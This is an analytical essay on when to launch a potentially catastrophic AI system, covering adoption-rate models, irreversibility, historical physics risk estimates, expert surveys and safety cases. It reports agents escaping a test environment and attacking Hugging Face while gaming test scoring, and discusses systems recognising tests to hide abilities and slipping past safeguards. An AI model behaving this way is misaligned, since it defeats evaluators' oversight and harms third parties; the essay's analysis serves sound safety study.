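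The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and to speed up later. In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. In a disaster, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it is 3.8 percent.

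By their formula, the first sectors switch sooner at the higher growth rate, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors switch later. One reason is that the possible damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a few years' delay matters less. The 60-year figure depends heavily on this second effect, because the example's 3.8 percent growth rate is just below its 4 percent discount rate. Where the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

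Companies left to themselves would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies would not bear. If governments cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

All of this assumes that people learn equally fast whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that many misuses can come to light without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that people might learn from early use, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

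### Knowledge that comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that laboratory tests can reveal an AI system's direct effects but other effects appear only once people change their behaviour in response. An AI system in schools might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by providing personal tuition. A short trial could detect the harm and miss the benefit. A new social media algorithm could look harmless at first and do damage once it was in wide use.

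His model has two periods. Using the system brings a benefit b in each period, but a harmful system also does damage d, which is larger than b. The regulator thinks the chance that the system is harmful is μ. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

If adoption is reversible, full adoption in the first period is worth

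b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing if the system proves safe. Adoption is therefore worthwhile when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own payoff.)

If the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the second period has a weight of 0.9, a regulator who could learn nothing would allow the system only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent, while one who can learn from use and withdraw the system should allow it up to 39 percent. At 30 percent, the first period is worth −0.2 on average, but the chance of continuing with a safe system adds 0.63.

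If adoption is irreversible, the regulator can hold back further expansion after bad news but cannot withdraw what is already in use. With the same numbers and a 20 percent chance of harm, the best plan is to adopt in about 69 percent of the economy first, instead of all of it. If the chance of harm is 26 percent, the best plan is to adopt in 47 percent of the economy instead of none. At a 30 percent chance, the best plan is not to adopt at all.

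Gans compares learning from use with what he calls lab learning, which Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period.

| Source of knowledge | Reversible | Irreversible, worth adopting on present knowledge | Irreversible, not worth adopting on present knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower | Faster, unless the risk is too high |
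| Laboratory | No change | Slower | No change |

Gans mainly has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which a society can observe and survive. After a catastrophe, nobody could act on what they had learned, so when a launch could cause one, learning from the system's use helps only if smaller failures give warning first.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In practice, people learn about AI both by studying it over time and by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. At each date, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, either by developing it further or by deploying it more widely, and it can never scale back down. Information arrives as the scale increases and as time passes, and some side effects may be visible only after enough scaling and enough time.

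The technology is either good or bad, and the further the company scales it, the more society gains or loses. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it may escape part of the harm or collect an outsized share of the gains.

An adaptive speed limit caps how far a company may scale a technology by each date. The company pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it currently knows. The cap can rise faster after good news and may stop rising after bad news.

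For example, suppose people can learn whether the system from the two-period example is safe only by using it, and a trial release at 5 percent of full scale is enough to find out within a year. If the system is safe, 5 percent of the gain arrives on time and the rest arrives a year late, for a total of 95.25. If it is dangerous, the trial does 5 percent of the full harm, a loss of 4, even if nobody can withdraw the released system. The trial is worth (95.25 − 4)/2, or about 45.6, compared with 10 for a full launch. The regulator therefore sets the cap at 5 percent for the first year and lifts it only if the system proves safe.

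Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem shows that when the regulator does not know what the company knows or wants, no other system of taxes and limits gives society a higher expected payoff in the worst case than such a cap. If the company has no private information, the regulator can do no better than it would by steering the technology itself. If the company does know more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because the company is more willing to gamble than society is, any evidence that persuades it to hold back would also persuade society. In the example, a company that privately knew the system was dangerous would skip the trial and spare society a loss of 4, but one that knew it was safe would still have to wait, at a loss of 4.75.

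The second theorem assumes a finite number of technology levels. It shows that, among all the rules that give this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A rule that also rewarded the company for moving closer to the cap could look just as good at the start, but the regulator would later do better to drop the reward. This matters because governments can rarely bind their successors. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), in which the company learns only by experimenting, had recommended a fixed tax together with a hard quota on experiments.

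The guarantee covers society's expected payoff, so a catastrophe can still happen under the best cap. The regulator also needs a starting probability that the technology is bad and an estimate of how much harm each level would do. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. Their model has a single company, and a rival outside the regulator's reach would weaken the case for holding that company back.

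They also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. But the lack of harm is weak evidence that going ahead was right, because even if the chance of serious harm had been 10 percent, it would have been avoided nine times out of ten.

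### When a small release is already irreversible

A developer can apply this idea through staged release, giving the system to a few users, watching what happens and then deciding whether to expand. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, draws on management research to warn that proceeding in steps does not always preserve an option. To preserve one, the developer needs a real right to stop, a limit on the losses the early step can cause, and a later decision that could still go either way.

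Limiting the harm from a trial is the hardest condition to meet with a dangerous AI system. In the example, the trial does only 5 percent of the full harm because harm is proportional to use. Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly assume that society's losses grow smoothly from zero as the level rises. If a dangerous system could cause the whole loss of 80 during a small trial, for instance by escaping its developer's control, the trial would be worth (95.25 − 80)/2, or about 7.6. That is less than the 10 from launching fully at once, because the trial would delay most of the gain without preventing any of the harm.

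A trial can also be too small to reveal much. Under Gans's assumption, a release at 5 percent of full scale would have only a 5 percent chance of exposing a dangerous system. An owner who launched fully after a year with no sign of danger would get an expected value of 9.5, again less than from launching at once. If the trial exposed half of dangerous systems, the expected value would be 26.6. The value of a small trial therefore depends on whether a few users can reveal most of what full use would reveal. Ordinary faults may well show up in a small trial, but a danger that arises only when millions of copies interact would not.

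Whether the developer can stop depends on how it releases the model. It can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, it cannot recall even one downloaded copy. Switching off a model also does not take back instructions for making a weapon that it has already given to a user.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. This can happen when people come to depend on a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. Even a developer that keeps full control of its system could become unable to withdraw it if hospitals or power companies had built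 their work around it.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it. By that standard, a developer can make a release more reversible in advance, for example by keeping an older system ready to take over. Gans similarly argues for funding several AI designs at once. If a harmful design is the only one that works, a regulator who discovers the harm has nothing to switch to. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors at the expense of safety and efficiency.

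### Waiting can close options too

One objection is that delay also causes irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people who die during the wait. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If every loss counted, irreversibility could not favour waiting over launching.

In the formal argument, a choice is irreversible only if it removes options that the decision-maker would otherwise have later. Deaths during the wait are permanent, but the survivors can still decide to launch, so the deaths count as part of the loss from delay. In the example, a year's delay reduces the gain by 5 percent, which is twice the yearly loss implied by Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40. With the example's other numbers unchanged, launching now would be better than waiting only if a year's delay reduced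 the gain by more than 80 percent.

For an individual, however, the option to benefit from a later launch can expire. A patient who will die within the year gets nothing from a safer launch next year, so for that patient launching now is worth 10 and waiting is worth zero. Adding up everyone's losses gives the right average for the population, but patients who die during the wait still lose that option.

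A pause that becomes permanent, however, removes the option to launch for everyone. According to an OECD chapter on the subject, both the costs of a policy and the benefits it gives up can be irreversible. The calculation then has to include the chance that waiting ends in a permanent ban. In the example, waiting remains better as long as that chance is below 79 percent. If the world would decline without the system, so that never launching is worth −50 instead of zero, the limit drops to 17 percent.

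When the system is probably safe, a much smaller chance of a permanent ban is enough to favour launching now. If the chance of danger is 10 percent and never launching again is worth zero, launching now is worth 82 and waiting is worth 85.5. A chance of a permanent ban above about 4 percent would then favour launching now. The possibility of a permanent ban is therefore a strong argument against delay when the system is very likely to be safe, but a weak one when it is as likely to be dangerous as safe.

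None of these models estimates how likely a pause is to become permanent. Bostrom's worry about an international body that keeps postponing the launch suggests that this depends on how the pause is set up. A ban that stays until repealed is more likely to last than one that expires on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap allows further progress when the evidence is good enough, and their second theorem implies that the regulator would have no reason to abandon this rule. But their regulator wants only what is best for society, whereas a real one might fear being blamed for a disaster more than for a delayed cure.

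## Where can a credible probability of catastrophe come from?

Every rule described so far needs a probability of catastrophe, but not an exact one. In the earlier example where safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people now alive should want the launch once the risk is below 18.6 percent, whether that risk is 2 percent or 12 percent. If the goal is humanity's long-run survival, the threshold is 0.9 percent, so the estimate needs correspondingly better evidence.

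At least twice, scientists have had to judge whether an experiment could destroy the world. Both times, they had a better basis for their judgment than anyone has for AI.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, was considering whether an atomic explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse and burn the whole atmosphere. Three Manhattan Project scientists summarised the calculations of this risk in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. For the burning to spread, each region of air would have to gain more energy from nuclear reactions than it lost. The scientists found that hot air always radiates energy faster than the reactions supply it.

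Where they lacked a measurement, they assumed the worst. For example, nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they used a much higher reaction rate than experiments with nitrogen and other particles suggested. They still mentioned a distant chance that the burning could spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. As the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, they didn't give a probability of disaster or any result from which to derive one.

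The famous number comes from a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory. The interviewer, the novelist Pearl Buck, reported that Compton would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. Bethe (1946) had thought the public's concern was reasonable and needed detailed examination, but in the 1970s he wrote that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities".

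The figure has also changed in the retelling. Buck presented three in a million as the highest risk Compton would accept. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it as the probability of catastrophe, and Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million. Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that about three in a million really was the most risk Compton could accept in wartime. This is evidence about Compton's values, but not about how likely a bomb was to cause a catastrophe.

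According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, the physicist Max Tegmark wants companies building superintelligence to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of it. The name is unfortunate, given where Compton's figure probably came from. Tegmark himself calculated a 90 percent chance that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

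### The collider reviews

Physicists faced a similar question before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven, New York. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing strange quarks, which would convert the nuclei around it into strange matter and eventually consume the Earth. This could happen only if strange matter were stable, negatively charged strangelets could last, the collider made one, it survived being slowed down by ordinary matter, and it then started a runaway reaction. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

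They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays produce collisions like those in the collider, and the Moon has survived them for 4.5 billion years. One group of physicists used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on how cautious the assumptions were. Another group used the rate at which stars explode, and its main bound was 2 in 100 million.

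Kent objected to both groups' conclusions. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth means 60,000 expected deaths, and a 2 in 100 million chance means 120. In the first version of its paper, the Moon group had said that an even weaker bound, 1 in 10,000, left a comfortable margin of error. The other group wrote that its bound made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. But that bound allowed a risk of up to 2 in 100 million every ten years, so the chance of destroying the Earth over the whole period could be as high as 63 percent.

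Kent calculated that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation-protection policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 10^−15 a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. The second group's bound was two million times higher. Kent added that this bound is the largest risk that fits the astronomical observations, not an estimate of the true risk, which might be zero.

After Kent's criticism, the Moon group withdrew its reassurances and based its case on theory. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get fresh approval. He wanted society to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

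Even with these faults, the physicists were in a much stronger position than AI developers. They could list the steps a disaster required and check them against well-tested theory, and similar events had already occurred many times in nature. Gold nuclei also behave the same way whether or not anybody is studying them, which may not be true of an AI system. AI developers have no tested theory for predicting what a new system will try to do, and their experience with weaker systems may not carry over to a stronger one.

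The closest AI equivalent of the atmospheric argument is that a system lacks the skills to escape human control. If that is true, its owner does not need a probability of escape, just as Bethe did not need a probability of ignition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites broad agreement that general-purpose AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, but disagreement about later systems. The argument stops holding as systems improve. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. They did not escape human control for good, but a developer can no longer simply assume that its agents are unable to leave a test.

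### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The calculation supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

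0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the original result. Almost all of it comes from the second product, which sets a floor under the estimate. A more precise calculation of P(X | A) cannot lower that floor.

The assumed one in a thousand chance of a flawed argument is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which estimates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some serious errors never lead to retraction. One of the collider papers needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 percent chance overall. Five years after the collider opened, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument: the Earth's survival is weaker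 evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe that it had not survived. Their correction still left the risk below one in a trillion a year.

This problem is worst for very small probabilities. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the machine would cause a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If there were a one in a billion chance that the argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster in that case, the probability of disaster would be at least 10^−18, which is still tiny but 10^22 times Mangano's figure.

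Several independent arguments can support a lower probability of catastrophe than one argument can. The same study argued first that black holes would evaporate, and then that any which did not evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge. If both claims were wrong, it argued, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

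One objection is that any argument might contain a flaw, so this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

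If errors are rare, the formula hardly changes a moderately high estimate. In AI, however, the chance of a serious flaw in a safety argument is far higher than one in a thousand. Suppose a developer calculates a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, but there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is unsound and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is 0.08 percent plus 2 percent, or about 2.1 percent, which is about twenty times the developer's figure.

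The correction also lowers very high estimates. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. A reader might put the risk at 99 percent if the argument is sound and 10 percent if it is not. If that reader sees a 30 percent chance that the argument is unsound, their overall estimate should be about 72 percent.

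### What researchers say when asked

Without a calculation like the physicists', most people quote surveys. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, most recently in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues and had 1,580 respondents after removing those invited by mistake. Asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, researchers gave a median of 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

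The estimates behind the median vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in one large survey answered the same question with figures from 0 to 100 percent. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and it thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in the venues it used.

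The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a 56-year gap. If researchers are this inconsistent about their own field's progress, their answers about extinction deserve at least as much doubt.

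*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question. Their agreement with the human median is weak evidence that the median is right, because the models learned from human writing, which presumably included many discussions of these surveys.

People at AI companies have published their own estimates of the probability. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two higher estimates. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, including one with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

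| Who | Estimate | Event | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents (median) | 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
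| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These people know more than most about current systems, but they are not a representative sample. Palisade Research admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The figures also change in retelling, as Compton's did. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the newspaper summarized this as "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

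A larger difficulty is that most of these people gave general forecasts, while the formulas need the chance of catastrophe if a particular system is launched at a particular time. A general forecast also accounts for the chance that nobody launches such a system, or that somebody makes it safe first. Suppose one researcher sees a 20 percent chance that anyone will launch a superintelligence and a 50 percent chance that the launch would end in catastrophe. Another is sure that somebody will launch one and sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Both would forecast a 10 percent chance of catastrophe overall. With a launch threshold of 18.6 percent, the first should oppose a launch today and the second should support it.

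Williams at least states a condition, but the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared two courses of action. They answered in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's earlier answers and can revise their own. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual, and that five did with practical safeguards. That comparison is closer to what a developer needs. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and the world could recover from either.

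Researchers' policy preferences do not reveal their probabilities either. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents to a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person who gives great weight to future generations could take that position while estimating the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent.

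### Can forecasters earn trust?

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to improve on surveys by asking AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI, then measuring how accurate they were. In late spring 2026 it asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of the world's population. In an article published in Greek by Insider.gr, Bloomberg's writers call the institute's work the best attempt they know of. They conclude that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds that it will are worryingly high, and they admit that nobody knows.

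Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for frequent events. A weather forecaster who says "30 percent" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, there is almost no record to check. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives 20 percent. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the result favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. Someone who had trusted them equally should now place 55 percent of that trust in the first and 45 percent in the second.

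Forecasters can instead build a track record on earlier events, such as how quickly capabilities improve or whether agents break out of test environments. A poor record would be a good reason to distrust someone's catastrophe forecast, but a good one is less informative, because someone can predict next year's models very well without knowing whether people could regain control of a much stronger one.

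### Models built from judgements

A causal model divides a catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each one, as physicists did with the five conditions for a strangelet disaster. For AI, the steps might be that a system acquires a harmful goal, has the skills to pursue it, gets past its safeguards, spreads beyond its developer's reach and defeats attempts to stop it. If each step has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 33 percent. At 60 percent a step the total is 8 percent, and at 40 percent it is 1 percent. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different totals. The model is still useful because it shows where they disagree and which step would be worth studying.

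A model of this kind also leaves out any route to disaster that its builder did not think of. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory but had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

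Evidence for the individual steps toward an AI catastrophe is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for most components of loss of control, and describes the probability that policymakers face as indeterminate. It concludes that the uncertainty is large enough to justify sustained study. That is a reasonable use of weak evidence, but it doesn't give a developer a probability to put into a formula.

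Timing models often take the total risk from someone's judgement and calculate its consequences. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control within 18 months. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says he uses the group's judgements, not estimated parameters. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, while 25 percent would correspond to 0.29, about a fifth as much. The equations offer no way to choose between these starting probabilities.

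Experiments may eventually replace some of these judgements. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends measuring how likely each of the main methods of control is to succeed. It cites an MIT research programme on using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones. Good measurements would provide an observed success rate for one step of the chain, but developers would still have to extrapolate that rate to systems more capable than any tested.

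### Tests that a system can recognise

Evaluations of a finished system have an obvious advantage over expert opinion, because they produce counts. If a system goes through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. (At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent.)

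Estimating the probability of catastrophe from that count requires knowing how many failures of a given kind lead to one disaster, and no one knows this. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a system that handles a billion requests a year could still fail a million times, though most of those failures would do little harm. The trials must also resemble use after launch, both in the tasks people give the system and in how it behaves while doing them.

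The second condition fails if a system can tell that it is being tested. A dangerous system that recognised a test might hide its abilities or behave well until it was in use. In the earlier example, a pass on a test that caught 95 percent of dangerous systems lowered the owner's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 30.5 to 6.9 percent. If dangerous systems recognised the test 60 percent of the time and then behaved exactly like safe ones, the test would catch only 41 percent of them, and a pass would lower the estimate only to 22.9 percent. If they always recognised the test, a pass would leave the estimate at 30.5 percent.

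A system that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again, so repeating the test does not solve the problem. A failed test is still more informative than a pass, but a system that treats everything as an exercise might do things in a test that it would not do in real use.

This matters even if systems have no long-term plan. SMARTmania reports that after the Hugging Face attack, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had joined in mainly to work out how their test was scored and to game it. The test's results would therefore have been a poor guide to the agents' skill at the intended task. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use and study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. But they still have to judge how often a system recognises that it is being tested, and that judgement determines how much weight they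 can give a pass.

### Safety cases and the people who rely on them

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with tests, theory or operating experience. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. AI developers have begun to write such arguments for parts of their systems.

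A good safety case makes errors easier to find, but it does not necessarily produce a probability. If it does, the figure is still P(X | A), the risk assuming the case is sound. Incidents and outside reviews can provide evidence of how often such cases fail, but safety cases for advanced AI are so new that there is almost no such record.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about whether the people who read safety cases understand the system. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system. Now companies are under pressure to release quickly, and AI tools can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. They propose requiring decision-makers to demonstrate their understanding as a separate part of the decision.

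The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to consider. A document called the Understanding Basis sets out why the available knowledge is sufficient. It must show that the argument is consistent and supported by evidence, and that any conflict with outside knowledge is explained. It must also identify deliberate simplifications and show that they are true enough for the purpose. The single launch date in Bostrom's models, for instance, would need this kind of defence.

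The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make this particular decision. Tests are meant to back up the claim. The decision-maker might have to defend the safety case without help from AI, find the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument, or predict how the case would change if one piece of evidence proved weaker than expected. The decision-maker may rely on an expert if they disclose this and give good reasons for trusting that expert.

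The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A decision-maker may need only the result of an evaluation, without knowing how it works internally. But if the decision depends on an assumption they only half understand, they should resolve the doubt, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. A requirement like this might have helped with the collider. An official who had to explain why a risk of up to 2 in 100 million every ten years made 500 million years of operation safe would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

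Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two examples, a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent and the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They managed to apply it to both, and writing down what someone needed to understand led them to change the system, the safety argument and even the decision. But they played the roles themselves and have not yet checked whether the proposed tests can identify who understands.

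Understanding a system does not produce a probability either. The designers of Castle Bravo were experts and still left out the reaction that mattered most. The method could plausibly reduce the chance that a safety argument contains an unnoticed flaw, though by how much is unknown. Barrett and colleagues add that it may be worth knowing that a highly advanced system can't be understood. Under their method, that gap should count against launching if the decision depends on what is not understood.

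### A rough number or none

Some philosophers and risk analysts think a decision-maker should use a rough probability if no better one is available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against its final launch. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

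On this view, an owner who refuses to state a probability of catastrophe is still acting on one. An owner who launches for the sake of people now alive, and who accepts the earlier example's other figures, is acting as if the risk were below 18.6 percent. Stating the number lets other people ask where it came from. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton acknowledges that his own estimate has little behind it. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he told the BBC, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*, and he added that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

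The opposing position is that a probability with neither a track record nor a tested model behind it should not be enough to permit a launch. For decades, Compton's figure looked like the result of a calculation. Kent objected that the collider reviews left acceptable risk to the personal standards of scientists whom the laboratories had chosen to consult, and his objection applies here too. A developer that supplies its own probability has an even more direct interest in a low one. If several developers make honest but imperfect estimates, the first to launch may well be one whose estimate is too low.

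Anyone who holds this position has to explain why a rough number may justify waiting but not launching. Waiting also harms people, and a 10 percent estimate is just as uncertain when someone uses it to argue for delay. The best answer is that a launch is usually harder to reverse than a pause, which supports a higher standard of evidence for launching.

How reliable a safety argument needs to be depends on the launch threshold. Suppose the argument has a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 10 percent. The overall risk is then at least 1 percent, however low the argument's own estimate is. For people now alive, the threshold is 18.6 percent, so that 1 percent hardly matters and a rough estimate may be good enough. For humanity's long-run survival, the threshold is 0.9 percent, so the 1 percent alone rules out the launch. If independent reviewers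 halved the chance that the argument is unsound, the minimum risk would fall to 0.5 percent, leaving about 0.4 percentage points for all the dangers the argument does take into account.

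## How do errors in the estimates distort the decision?

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can be right on average and still lead to launches that are too risky. Suppose a developer assesses many systems and overrates the danger as often as it underrates it. It launches the systems with low estimates and holds back the rest. Some of the low estimates are low because the system is safe, and others because the assessors missed something. The launched systems will therefore be more dangerous on average than the developer believes, even if everyone was honest and careful.

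### The optimizer's curse

When people rank options by imperfect estimates and pick the highest, they tend to choose one whose estimate was too high. On average, that option turns out worse than they expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. Let A be that option and B the option that is really best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so A's must average zero or more.

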